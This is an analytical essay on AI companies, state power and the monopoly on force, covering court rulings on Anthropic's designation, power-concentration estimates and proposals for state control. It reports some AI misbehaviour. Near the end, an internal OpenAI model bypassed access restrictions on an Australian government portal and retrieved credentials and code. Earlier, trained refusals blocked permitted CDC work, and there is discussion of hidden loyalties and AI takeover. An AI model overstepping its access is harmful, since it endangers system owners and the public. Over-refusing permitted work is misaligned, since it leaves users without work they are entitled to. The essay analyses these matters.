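Cunningham and colleagues were more cautious, finding in September 2026 that the feedback loops in AI research were not yet strong enough to sustain themselves. A loop sustains itself only if each improvement in AI speeds up research enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding the next improvement. Otherwise, AI still makes research faster, but the acceleration fades unless people keep adding chips and staff. This finding is compatible with Amodei's observation, since a loop can speed up progress considerably before it becomes self-sustaining.

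People who accept Cotra's mechanism and people who reject it should disagree mainly about whether the loop will cross that threshold. Neither tests of current models nor the history of the race so far can settle that question. The "not yet" in Cunningham and colleagues' finding also leaves it open.

### Forethought's estimates

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), published by Forethought in November, is a rare attempt to quantify this risk. It estimates a chance of about 23 percent that fewer than 25 people will end up controlling humanity's future. The routes that involve only the leader of an AI company add up to about 8 percent, while heads of government account for most of the risk. The two most likely routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI and a democratic leader who joins forces with a leading AI company.

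The estimates assume that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. A reader who doubts either assumption would lower the estimates. For example, someone who sees a 50 percent chance that both hold, and thinks control by a few people would be impossible unless they do, would cut the 8 percent estimate to 4 percent. The summer's incidents suggest that AI systems do not yet reliably do what the people controlling them intend.

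The author says the ranges are wide and the figures mix gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates. The model may keep the guesses consistent with each other, but it cannot make them more reliable, so the difference between 8 percent and, say, 5 or 15 percent means little.

The 8 percent estimate also differs from the chance that a company will gain a decisive military capability. A company strong enough to defy its government would worry Thompson and Smith, but it would not count towards the estimate if it never tried to control anything. A company leader might also take control mainly through persuasion or money, without being able to defeat an army.

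The figure is low because nonplus expects a company's home government to notice the company's growing strength and to be able to restrain it. Much of that ability comes from the government's control over electricity, chips and courts, and the government is likely to keep most of this control for years. It may find it harder to notice the danger in time if the company keeps its strongest systems to itself.

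## Whether a supplier's limits on military use take over public authority

A company that could never defeat an army can still affect how it fights by deciding what to sell and on what terms. When Pete Hegseth announced Anthropic's supply-chain-risk designation in February 2026, he accused the company of going further, writing that its true objective was "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Two federal courts have since ruled on the dispute, one in California for Anthropic in August and one in Washington against it in September.

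If a supplier turns the Pentagon down and the Pentagon does the same thing with another company's product, the supplier has made the decision more expensive but has not vetoed it. A supplier's limit takes over public authority to the extent that it prevents officials from carrying out their own choice in the time they have. That depends heavily on whether the supplier refuses to sell, restricts use by contract, trains a model to refuse, or can switch off or alter a system already in service.

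### Refusing to sell and restricting use by contract

A supplier that refuses to sell to the military limits the state's choices but does not make those choices for it. If a drone maker refuses on moral grounds, the effect on the army is much the same as if the company had gone bankrupt. Officials learn of the refusal before they have built plans around the product, and they can buy from a competitor, develop something themselves or ask Congress for the power to compel the company.

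A contractual limit constrains the state more, but the state has agreed to it, and a clause cannot stop an officer from typing a forbidden request. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its two limits on the military's use of Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, and could not see what the Department asked the model. A monitoring program scored each request for risk, but Anthropic could not read the scores and the program could not block anything. If the Department had used Claude for mass surveillance, the company would probably have learned of it from a journalist, if at all. It could then have gone to court or ended the relationship.

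A contractual limit comes closer to a veto when the company decides on exceptions as they arise. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Department, told the court that Anthropic's leaders said at a December 2025 meeting that officials would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the limits. If missiles were minutes away and only an autonomous system could respond fast enough, a company executive would be deciding by telephone on a particular use of force.

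This offer was a concession, since the limit would otherwise have had no exceptions. Yet a flat ban gives the company less say in any given crisis than a flexible one, even though it may leave the army worse off. The two sides could have avoided the problem by writing the exceptions down in advance. Judge Rita Lin, who wrote the California judgment, found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any part in operational decisions beyond this offer and the limits themselves.

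### Trained refusals and off switches

A developer that trains a model to refuse certain requests decides beforehand what the model should turn down. The model then applies that decision without anyone consulting the company, including in cases nobody there has seen. It can therefore block work that the company would gladly have allowed. This happened in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, when the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some of the agency's requests. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem, and Lin found nothing to suggest that the CDC thought the refusals malicious or even negligent.

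Whether such a refusal replaces a public decision depends largely on what the buyer knew. If the military has tested a model and found that it will not choose targets without a human, officers can plan around that, as they plan around a truck that cannot cross a river. If nobody told them about the limit, they may give an order during an operation and discover that the company had already decided against it. A vague limit can have the same effect even when the company has disclosed it, because officers cannot tell in advance which orders it covers.

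A company has the most control when it can disable or alter a system that the army already relies on. After a commander gives a particular order, the company can stop the army from carrying it out. This replaces the state's decision with the company's, at least until the army finds a substitute for the system.

In a memo of 2 March, Michael warned that Anthropic might interfere during an operation. Anthropic gave evidence that it could not, and the government did not rebut it. The Department runs fixed copies of Claude that Anthropic cannot reach, change or shut down. To change the model's behaviour, Anthropic has to train a new one, which the Department and its cloud providers test before the Department approves it. The government's lawyers eventually dropped the claim about interference during an operation and argued instead that Anthropic might hide something harmful in a future version,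 so the case became mainly about training.

### The California judgment

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge the designations in different courts. On 27 August Lin set aside the designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252. That law lets the secretary exclude a supplier because of the risk that "an adversary" may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system. Lin read it as aimed at hidden tampering, whereas Anthropic had stated its limits openly. She held that a supplier does not become a potential adversary by asking probing questions or stubbornly insisting on its terms. The government argued that a company so hostile in public might turn to sabotage if it did not get its way, but Lin found nothing to support that claim.

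She also found that officials had skipped steps the law requires. Hegseth declared that no milder measure would be enough, but the record did not show that anyone had considered one. The Department's regulations call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. The only assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time. He wrote it one business day after Hegseth publicly ordered the designation. The morning after the designation became final, he emailed Anthropic to say that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

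On free speech, Judge Lin concluded that officials had punished Anthropic for criticizing them. Michael's memo cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason the risk had grown. The Department had accepted the two limits for about two years, during which it gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance and praised Claude's performance. No official had recorded a supply-chain concern about the company before the dispute became public. The government replied that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly.

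The timing is weaker evidence of retaliation than Lin allowed. Amodei refused the Pentagon's terms and criticized them in the same public statement on 26 February, so the punishment the next day could have been a response to the refusal or to the criticism. Two days earlier, Hegseth had also tied his threat to the contract term. The breadth of the punishment is better evidence. Trump's order covered every federal agency, and the regulator of housing finance announced that it was dropping Claude. Concern about an unreliable model in weapons would not, by itself, explain an order that reached housing officials. Hegseth's ban on all business between Anthropic and military contractors went further, and the government's lawyers conceded that no statute authorized it.

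Lin also held that Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to respond before the government acted, but she rejected the company's separate claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers. Anthropic won the right to compete for government work without being punished for its views. It did not gain a veto, because the judgment leaves the Department free to choose another supplier.

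### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

On 25 September 2026, the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation, under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (41 U.S.C. § 4713), in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (No. 26-1049, 192 F.4th 537). Judge Neomi Rao joined Judge Gregory Katsas in the majority, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

The 2018 Act is worded more broadly than section 3252. It covers the risk that someone may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, take data from it "or otherwise manipulate" it, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's analysis. The majority held that a company can manipulate a product even with good motives. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026), a news site's account with long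 extracts from the opinion, reports that Katsas had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions". He wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". He said he had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law. The courts could therefore rule differently on the two designations even though neither thought Anthropic was a saboteur.

Training mattered to the majority because Anthropic uses it to shape what Claude will do. The company had said it had no back door or remote switch. Katsas answered that each new version brings new training, and that the Department cannot keep using AI systems "trapped in amber". MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes his conclusion that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training". The Department could therefore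 reasonably fear that a critical defence system might "fail to engage".

Lin had considered the same danger and thought testing would deal with it. The Department tests each new model on its intended tasks and decides when to install it, and it had not explained why those tests would miss a hidden flaw. Katsas has a fair answer, because no set of tests can include every request that officers will make in a war, and a refusal may appear only in a rare situation. But the same is true of any company's model, and Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026), a report on the May hearing, points out that opacity is not unique to Claude. Sharon Swingle, the government's lawyer, told the judges that the main issue was trust, and that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines".

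By announcing two limits, Anthropic showed that it is willing to set limits, which makes a third more likely, but it also told the Department which uses to check. A supplier that agreed to everything and secretly trained its model to refuse some uses would be far more dangerous to an army. The Department would have had no dispute with such a supplier in February because it would not have known about the restrictions.

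The outcome also depended partly on how much the judges were willing to defer to the government. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the court asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable, and it resolved ambiguities in the law in the government's favour because national security was at stake. The court accepted the CDC's experience as evidence that Claude might refuse a government user, whereas Lin had discounted that episode because the CDC was not using the version built for national security.

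The two courts contradict each other on speech. The majority agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy, but found that the Department had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term. Michael's memo supports both readings, because it lists the company's contract terms and its behaviour in the press among the reasons the risk had grown. The courts were also judging different actions. Katsas's explanation is more believable for a designation that removes Claude from the Department's supply chain than for an order that reached housing officials.

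### Henderson's dissent

Henderson thought the majority read "manipulate" too broadly. In her view, "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function" show what kind of conduct the list covers, so "manipulate" should cover only intentionally subversive and deceptive acts. Lawyers often read lists this way, so that a sign banning "guns, knives and other objects" from a courtroom does not ban handkerchiefs. The text also gives the majority's reading some support, since Congress attached "maliciously" to only one item in the list.

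Her practical objection is harder to answer. Bot Mutiny quotes her as concluding that the law was not meant for "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". Whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. Suppliers would then have little freedom in practice to decline a term, although Amodei and Hegseth had both seemed to take that freedom for granted.

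Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks how far the majority's reasoning goes. Would it make a supply-chain risk of a logistics contractor that refuses to send staff into a war zone without protection, or a cloud company that says it will cut off a customer who doesn't pay? The cloud company looks like the better fit, because it would be denying the use of a technology product, which is what the 2018 Act is about. National Law Review expects that the government could now use the Act against domestic suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs, although people have usually associated the Act with hostile or compromised suppliers.

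### What happened over Venezuela

The government's best evidence that Anthropic might interfere with a particular operation came from the capture of Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president, on 3 January 2026. The government relies on a conversation between an Anthropic executive and a contractor whose software the military was using. Michael told the California court that the executive had questioned Claude's use in an operation. He had written in his memo that the existing contract clearly permitted that use, and that the executive raised the question during active military operations.

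The California judgment does not name the operation or the contractor. Bot Mutiny reports that the D.C. Circuit identified them more closely, using news stories that Anthropic had put into the record. According to those stories, Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir about its technology's role in capturing Maduro. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding, but Michael wrote that it "raised material doubts as to whether they would cause their software to stop working".

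Lin found large gaps in this evidence. The record does not show whether the executive doubted Claude's ability to do the job, the operation's legality, or its morality. Asking whether Claude could do the job would not be an attempt to stop the operation. Michael named nothing that Anthropic had done to prevent the use. It is undisputed that Amodei told the Department, before the designation, that Anthropic did not object to its tools being used in that situation.

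Later accounts make the episode sound more like an objection than a question. According to Steptoe, the D.C. Circuit relied on evidence that Anthropic had said a potential operation would violate Claude's terms of use. MeriTalk describes a dispute over whether the contract barred Claude's use in an overseas operation. An executive who says a use breaches the contract is making a claim with legal consequences, unlike one who only asks a question. If Anthropic made such a claim, the Department had good reason to wonder what would happen in the next operation. But the company denied objecting, and nobody has said that Claude stopped working, even in the harsher accounts.

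### What the rulings decide

Both courts were deciding whether the government had followed procurement law, given fair notice and respected free speech. Judge Lin did not discuss a state monopoly on force, and Steptoe's and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's detailed accounts of the D.C. Circuit's reasoning do not mention one either. Citing the September ruling as a judicial finding that an AI company had usurped the state's authority would be a mistake.

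The majority held that Claude might not work when the military needed it, and that the company's motives were irrelevant. This test treats a principled refusal the same way as an unreliable product, such as a rifle that jams, even though the maker of a faulty rifle has not taken command of the troops. Passing or failing the test is therefore little evidence of who holds public authority. Michael came close to reading the decision as a ruling on that question. MeriTalk reports that he celebrated it by saying that no private company would "insert their opinions in the chain of command".

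In the ruling, Katsas wrote that balancing the risks of a new technology was the secretary's responsibility, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a case summary with the court's docket. That settles a question of authority within the government, how closely judges should supervise Hegseth, but it does not establish what a company owes him.

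Neither case is over. The designation under the 2018 Act remains in force, but the California court has permanently barred the government from enforcing the other measures. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, repeating all its arguments. Such petitions rarely succeed, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer thinks this one has a better chance than most because of the dissent and the conflict with the California court. The Clearinghouse still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November.

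### Starlink in Ukraine

SpaceX can switch off Starlink during a military operation, whereas Anthropic could not do so with Claude. Ukraine's army has relied on Starlink, a satellite internet service, since Russia's invasion in 2022. Accounts differ on what SpaceX's owner, Elon Musk, did with that power.

In September 2022 Ukraine wanted to use Starlink to guide explosive sea drones to the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea. Walter Isaacson's biography *Elon Musk* (2023) originally said that Musk had secretly ordered engineers to turn off coverage near the Crimean coast. Musk denied this, saying that coverage there had never been on and that he had refused an emergency request to activate it because doing so would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. Isaacson then corrected his account to match Musk's. Musk also said that US sanctions prevented SpaceX from serving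 Crimea without the American government's approval.

Reuters made a different allegation in July 2025. It reported that Musk had told engineers to cut service in parts of Ukraine, including areas around Kherson, during a Ukrainian counteroffensive in autumn 2022. It cited people familiar with the order and reported that Ukrainian troops lost their connections. SpaceX called the reporting inaccurate.

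If Musk's account of Crimea is right, he refused to extend a service. Ukraine lost an option it had wrongly believed it had, but it could still attack the fleet by other means. If Reuters is right about Kherson, he withdrew a service that soldiers were using in battle and had no time to replace. He could have had the same motive and the same fear of escalation both times, but only the withdrawal would have replaced Ukraine's decision with his own.

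Neither case challenged the American state, because Musk was dealing with a foreign government. But the United States had an interest in the outcome, and in June 2023 the Pentagon confirmed that it had signed a contract with SpaceX for Starlink service in Ukraine. A supplier under contract can still cut off service, but the contract lets officials set terms in advance for when it may do so.

### Patel's cancellation clause

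Dwarkesh Patel, who opposed the designation, used Starlink to explain why the Pentagon was still entitled to turn down Anthropic's terms. He imagined Musk negotiating a Starlink contract with a future Democratic administration and reserving the right to cancel if he determined that the military was using the service in a war Congress had not authorized. Patel thinks this condition sounds reasonable on its face, but that no military can give a contractor the power to shut off technology it has come to rely on. He would probably have refused Anthropic's deal too if he had been in Hegseth's place.

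Many people who distrust Musk would like the condition, since they might well agree that presidents should not fight wars without Congress. But the clause makes Musk the judge of whether Congress has authorized a particular war, which presidents and legislators have often disagreed about. People who would object to his deciding this cannot consistently say that a supplier's limits are fine whenever they are wise.

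The comparison between Starlink and Claude is only partly accurate. Starlink is a live service, so it stops working when the company cancels it. When Anthropic ends a contract, the copies of Claude that the Department already holds do not automatically stop working. They gradually fall behind newer models, which is the problem Katsas meant when he wrote about amber. The military would lose capability over months, so officials would have time to find a replacement. Patel's warning would apply in full if the Department used a model running on Anthropic's servers.

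### The difference that other suppliers make

Hegseth gave the best reason to doubt that Anthropic had a veto. According to an account that the government did not dispute, he told the company at the meeting of 24 February that the Department "had many other vendors to choose from" who had never raised Anthropic's concerns. Amodei repeatedly offered to help move the Department's work elsewhere. When a buyer can leave and the seller offers to help with the move, a disagreement over a restriction on use is an ordinary disagreement about terms.

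The argument weakens as the buyer comes to depend on one supplier. If only one company could defend the country's networks, it could leave them undefended by refusing to sell, even without an off switch. Four suppliers would be no better than one if all insisted on the same two limits.

The number of suppliers is only a rough measure of dependence, because switching takes time. The Department gave its own units 180 days to remove Claude, and Hegseth required Anthropic to keep supplying it for up to six months. Anthropic pointed out that this was odd. Keeping the model for another six months during a war with Iran was reckless if officials believed the company might sabotage them. More likely, they kept it because they could not do without it sooner, which would mean that walking away was slower and harder than Hegseth had implied. That gives some support to his worry about dependence, but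 not to his charge of sabotage.

A government can reduce its dependence on an AI supplier without telling any company what to sell. It can keep a second model installed and tested, hold its own copies of the models it uses, and write a long notice period into each contract. A supplier that changed its mind would then cause inconvenience instead of a crisis. These precautions cost money, but they would also protect the military if a supplier went bankrupt or suffered a cyberattack.

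The designation may instead weaken the Pentagon's position with suppliers. Trade associations told the California court that their members feared being treated the same way, without any prior findings or process. A company with doubts about a military use now has a reason not to sell to the Pentagon at all, since that may be safer than selling with conditions and later ending up in a dispute over them. If enough companies reach that conclusion, the Pentagon will have fewer alternatives the next time a supplier refuses.

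## Whether the principle requires state ownership or only state permission

A government that runs short of willing AI suppliers could take one over. Spencer Ackerman wants it to seize the whole industry, and Alex Karp thinks voters will eventually demand that. Both could appeal to the state monopoly on force if it covers frontier AI. But Weber wrote that others may use force to the extent that the state permits it, so a state can keep its monopoly while private owners hold weapons and even use them to fight. Anyone who argues from the monopoly to nationalization has to show that permission would not be enough for frontier AI, which depends on what a government can inspect, enforce and take back.

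### Letters of marque

The US Constitution contains an unusually clear case of the state permitting private force. Article I lets Congress "grant Letters of Marque and Reprisal", commissions that allowed a private shipowner to capture enemy vessels and profit from them. The owner supplied the ship, guns and crew, and the state supplied only the authority, without which the captures would have been piracy. According to *Schweikert Introduces Cybercrime Marque and Reprisal Authorization Act* (Office of Rep. David Schweikert, 2025), these commissions were central to maritime defence during the American Revolution and the later undeclared naval war with France.

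Congress kept control over the privateers it licensed. In the War of 1812, a privateer had to post a bond and keep a journal, and a court had to find his capture lawful before he could sell it. The president could revoke his commission at any time. Most maritime powers gave up privateering in the 1856 Declaration of Paris, but the United States never signed it.

Several members of the U.S. Congress want to revive letters of marque for use against criminals and hackers abroad. David Schweikert's House bill, the *Scam Farms Marque and Reprisal Authorization Act of 2025*, would let privately armed companies seize the "person and property" of people involved in cybercrime, and its possible targets include foreign governments. In December 2025 Senator Mike Lee introduced a bill that would license private groups to fight drug cartels on land and sea. In July 2026 he introduced another, the *Cyber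 Letters of Marque and Reprisal Act*.

Under Lee's cyber bill, the president could commission private hackers to disrupt or destroy the computer systems of foreign groups that he has named in a public registry. The hackers could use malware, but could not knowingly act against Americans. They would post a bond, which they could lose by breaking the terms, and keep a log of their activities for at least five years. If Congress also revived traditional letters of marque, the president could let the same companies operate at sea, on land, in the air or in space. The bill does not mention AI, but a company whose model can break through a defended network in less than a day would be a strong candidate for a commission.

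The controls are looser than those of 1812 in some respects. The bill has no clause on revoking a letter, and it requires the hackers to keep a log but does not require anyone to read it. A president could write revocation and log review into each letter but would not have to. The bill also bars lawsuits over anything a letter expressly authorizes, so if an American company wiped a foreign hospital's hijacked server, the hospital might have no remedy in a US court.

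Opponents mostly fear that licensed hackers would go rogue or hit the wrong target. A supporter quoted in The National (2026) replied that "people go rogue all the time already". The supporter overlooks that a company with the president's commission would be acting with American authority, so its attack on the wrong network would embarrass the United States in a way that a criminal's would not.

Neither version of Lee's cyber bill seems close to becoming law. The Senate version is in the Foreign Relations Committee and has had no activity since its introduction, according to PolicySoup's bill tracker, *S. 5000 (119th)*. Alexander Rudolph, who criticises Schweikert's bill as a licence for companies to "hack back", notes that earlier proposals of this kind also stalled.

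Senator Lee, a Republican, wants private companies to carry out cyberattacks in the same year that a Republican administration accused Anthropic of seizing military decisions. These positions are compatible because both sides care much more about who gives the orders than about who owns the tools. In *Lee Bill Authorizes American Hackers to Fight Foreign Cyberattacks* (2026), his office's announcement, Lee describes the hackers as acting "at the direction of the President".

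### Five degrees of state control

State ownership gives a government the most control over an AI company, and general law gives it the least. Under general law, the company answers to the same courts and agencies as any other business. Under licensing, the company also needs official approval to train or run its strongest models, and officials can withdraw that approval. Under state custody, the company keeps its ordinary business, but only the government holds the most dangerous versions of its models, such as copies without safeguards. Under emergency direction, the government orders a private company to supply something for a limited time, as the Defense Production Act allows.

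The effect of these measures depends on the threat. A company might defy the state openly, refuse to supply it, or gain control of the officials who are supposed to govern it.

| | A company that defies the state | A company that withholds supply | A company that controls officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| General law | Works only while police and courts can enforce it | Little, since refusing to sell is usually legal | Covers bribery, but not dependence |
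| Licensing | Can stop the company before it grows too strong | Little, unless the licence includes a duty to supply | Inspectors may notice, unless the company controls them too |
| State custody | Removes the dangerous copies, though the company could train more | The state's copy keeps working but becomes outdated | The copy keeps whatever loyalties the company trained into it |
| Emergency direction | Little, since a company that can defy the state can ignore the order | Strong, while the emergency lasts | May deepen the state's dependence |
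| Ownership | Ends the private rival, if the state can still take it over | Strong, if the staff stay | Removes the shareholders, but not the people who run the system |

The United States relies mostly on general law. In November the Justice Department announced a task force to coordinate its criminal and civil cases involving AI, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*. In October the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, demanded documents on safety incidents from Anthropic and OpenAI. *The Charter* (Herbst, 2026), a newsletter essay on the state's dependence on technology companies, calls this the strongest check so far but notes that the Commission is using laws not written for AI.

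Licensing is most useful early. Officials who find that a company's next model could defeat the army can refuse to let the company finish training it, but refusing a year later may achieve nothing. A licence also gives the government leverage over a company that barely needs government business. Federal work brought in only about 1 percent of Anthropic's revenue, according to its filing for a stock market listing, which Herbst cites. Withdrawing a licence could threaten most of the rest of that revenue, so it is a stronger threat than cancelling federal contracts.

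Emergency direction is mainly suited to the problem of withheld supply. In a statement quoted by Stratechery, Amodei called Hegseth's two February threats "inherently contradictory", because the supply-chain-risk designation treated Claude as a danger and the Defense Production Act treated it as essential. The threats don't strictly contradict each other, since a government can sensibly fear a supplier it cannot do without. But if officials thought the company might sabotage its models, forcing it to train a new one would make little sense as a way to protect the army.

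Owning part of a company can also give the state little control over it. On 6 October President Trump announced that taxpayers would receive a 40 percent stake in a new shipyard in Maryland. Herbst reports that the stake is in a subsidiary of the defence company Anduril, and that he could not find out whether it brings any say in what the subsidiary does. An agency that could close the yard would have more power over it than a shareholder without a vote.

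None of the five measures works very well against a company that controls officials. Nationalization may be the worst if it puts the officials and the AI system's designers in one organization, where each group has less reason to expose the other.

### Smith's missing option

Noah Smith wrote in Noahpinion that Anthropic's leaders must either use their AI to overthrow the nation-state or "submit to the nation-state's monopoly on the use of force", and that "there is simply no third option". This is nearly true as a matter of logic, since a company either accepts the state's final authority or does not. But submission can mean anything from obeying the ordinary courts to becoming a government department.

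Companies routinely submit to the state while keeping their property and their right to argue. A landlord, for example, submits when he disputes his tax bill in court and pays after losing. Anthropic declined to sell a product for two purposes, but it did not try to overthrow the government. Much like the landlord, it obeyed the June order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and took the supply-chain-risk designation to court.

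Smith's examples suggest that the principle requires only state permission. He complains that powerful AI agents are in everyone's hands "with no licensing requirements, monitoring, or centralized control", and he asks why the law treats them differently from guns. Gun laws regulate private owners without requiring most of them to give their guns to the army. Smith also says that nobody may own a nuclear bomb or a tank with a working gun, but the government can approve private ownership of the tank gun, so only the bomb is completely off limits. The bomb is a better analogy for a superintelligence that could defeat the army than for the agents on sale in 2026. To justify nationalization before such a superintelligence exists, Smith would have to show that the state cannot safely wait for it.

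An AI company could also remain privately owned in Ben Thompson's "subservient position", in which Congress and the president have the last word on how models are used. A privately owned power company is subservient in this sense if regulators set its prices and the government can order it to keep a hospital supplied. Thompson says he wants Anthropic to be an American AI champion. One version of his harsher alternative, removing Amodei, would presumably leave the shareholders owning the company under a new chief executive.

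Smith and Thompson could reply that permission works for power companies because those companies cannot fight back against the state. That is a much better argument for going beyond permission than any based on the word "monopoly".

### Cotra's two rules

Ajeya Cotra fears that an AI company could overpower governments, but the rules she proposes would leave it private. One option she considers is keeping several companies equally capable so that none could dominate. She doubts that governments could arrange this precisely, and she thinks a closer race would leave each company less time to make its AI safe.

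She would instead require a company to offer for sale any model it uses internally, to prevent it from gaining a secret lead. If a company had an AI that could design new weapons or break into any network, the army, the company's rivals and foreign buyers could buy the same AI and use it for defence. The developer could still have an advantage, since it might have far more chips to run the AI on, but it would not be the only one with access.

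The rule conflicts with efforts to keep dangerous abilities away from the public. Anthropic lets only selected organizations use Mythos 5, and a rule that anyone may buy it would help the teenager in Smith's example. If the company could sell a version with safeguards while its own staff used one without them, it would keep its secret lead. A strict rule would therefore bar the company from using any model too dangerous to sell, even internally. That would slow AI research considerably, which Cotra might count as an advantage. A looser rule could limit sales to approved buyers and require at least one of them to be independent of the company.

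Her other rule would require companies to train models to put obeying the law ahead of obeying the company, with internal controls that make it hard for the chief executive or anyone else to secretly train them differently. This rule matters more for the monopoly on force. Most controls threaten the company's leaders with fines or prison, and they fail when those leaders no longer fear the police. A model that will not help its own maker break the law still restrains them. If Lantern, the invented company that could defeat the army within a week, had trained its system this way, the system would refuse the founder's order to carry out a coup.

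This rule would not by itself settle the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, because obeying the law does not require doing everything the law allows. Any fault in the law would also become a fault in the rule. People outside the company cannot tell from its promises whether the training worked, so Cotra says both rules need a third party to verify compliance.

In the comments on Cotra's essay, a reader, Linch, predicted partial or full nationalization instead, with the executive branch choosing the values that companies train into their models. He thought this "fairly concerning". Cotra's rules at least give final authority to the law rather than to the president or the chief executive.

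### When the state cannot take its permission back

The best argument against relying on permission is that a licence is worth little if the state cannot revoke it. The state can lose that power because it depends on the company or because it cannot see what the company is doing. Officials might renew Lantern's licence every year, but if Lantern could ignore a refusal, the renewals would give them no control over the company.

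Herbst's example is the East India Company, which traded and governed in India under a charter from the British Crown. By 1803 its private army had between 200,000 and 260,000 men, about twice as many as the British army. Parliament tried for decades to restrain the Company, and the Crown took over its rule in India only after the uprising of 1857. Herbst concludes that the state could deal with the Company only in a crisis.

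Parliament was still able to take back the Company's permission in stages, ending most of its trading monopoly in 1813 and nearly all of its remaining trade in 1833. The Company's army was in India, but its directors lived in London, where the government could reach them. Amodei and Sam Altman also live under the government whose orders they might want to resist. The example better supports Herbst's point that withdrawing permission is difficult than the idea that it is impossible, because a state that waits longer has to replace more of the work the company does for it.

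Some dependence of this kind already exists. SpaceX flew 11 of the 12 largest American national security launches in 2025, while federal agencies supplied only about a fifth of its revenue, according to Herbst. Either could survive a split, but it would probably be harder on the government. The government has more choice in AI, since the Pentagon arranged in May for eight companies to put AI on its classified networks.

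Nationalization does not remove the difficulty of enforcement. If the state cannot enforce a licence because it needs the company's engineers, it will still need them after it buys the company, and they can resign. If it cannot enforce a licence because the company is stronger than the army, it cannot enforce a seizure either. The difficulty of enforcement is therefore a stronger reason to act early than to nationalize. Ownership helps with inspection because an owner has the right to look at everything, but a licence can include the same right. Even with that right, an owner who doesn't understand AI training may not find a loyalty hidden in a model.

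### Consent without enforcement in the White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to monitor their models for dangerous abilities and to stop them from hacking other systems. Each company would have an internal team to check these controls, an outside auditor to assess them and a board committee to oversee the results.

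Trump called the accord "morally binding", AP reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. The accord gives the government no new power to fine a company or block a model, according to Outlook India's *Trump Says AI Deal Is ‘Morally Binding’, Urges Tech Giants To ‘Self-Police’*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it also does not provide for a government-appointed auditor or a common way of testing models. Herbst quotes Elon Musk, who signed the accord for xAI, calling it "just generally grading each other's homework".

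The accord is almost the reverse of a letter of marque, which gave a privateer the state's permission and which the president could withdraw. The accord rests on consent that the companies gave and can withdraw. A signatory that dismissed its auditor would break a promise, though investors and the press might punish it for that.

The government has since added deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month and to adopt minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. They also "aim to" have their board committees meet by then. The deadlines make it easier for outsiders to notice a failure, but the White House statement includes no penalty for missing one.

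Binding rules could still follow. The signatories wrote that it may eventually make sense to turn these steps into law. In October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's analysis, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The outside auditors might also become the third party that Cotra wants, but only if someone other than the company chose them and decided what they checked.

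The accord the companies signed in September, however, is a poor measure of the government's actual power. By Weber's test, the June export order, which Anthropic obeyed at once, is better evidence. The order shows that the United States could still say no to a frontier developer in 2026, although it had no settled rules for when to do so.

### Which state's permission counts

Weber's monopoly applies only within a state's territory, but an AI agent in California can act on a computer in Canberra. In June 2026 an internal OpenAI model researching Australia's spending on medicines met access restrictions on a government website and looked for other ways in. Edison reports in *Australia Plans New Law to Hold AI Companies Liable* that the model entered non-public parts of a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, retrieved source code and credentials, and wrote files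 to the system. OpenAI says it found no sign that the model had reached patients' records, and that the model "took actions that we had not authorised it to take".

The intrusion did not breach the Australian state's monopoly as Weber defined it, because nobody used physical force. It is still relevant because an agent could reach a hospital's equipment or a power station by the same route. Australia had not permitted the intrusion, and American permission could not have made it lawful there.

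OpenAI discovered the intrusion in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* says that OpenAI sent the notice to a low-level public email inbox and that the agent broke no current Australian law. The police gave a narrower reason for not investigating: nobody had formally reported a crime. Intent is probably part of the difficulty, since hacking laws generally assume that a person meant to break in. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said nobody should be able to argue that they did not know "the computer was loaded".

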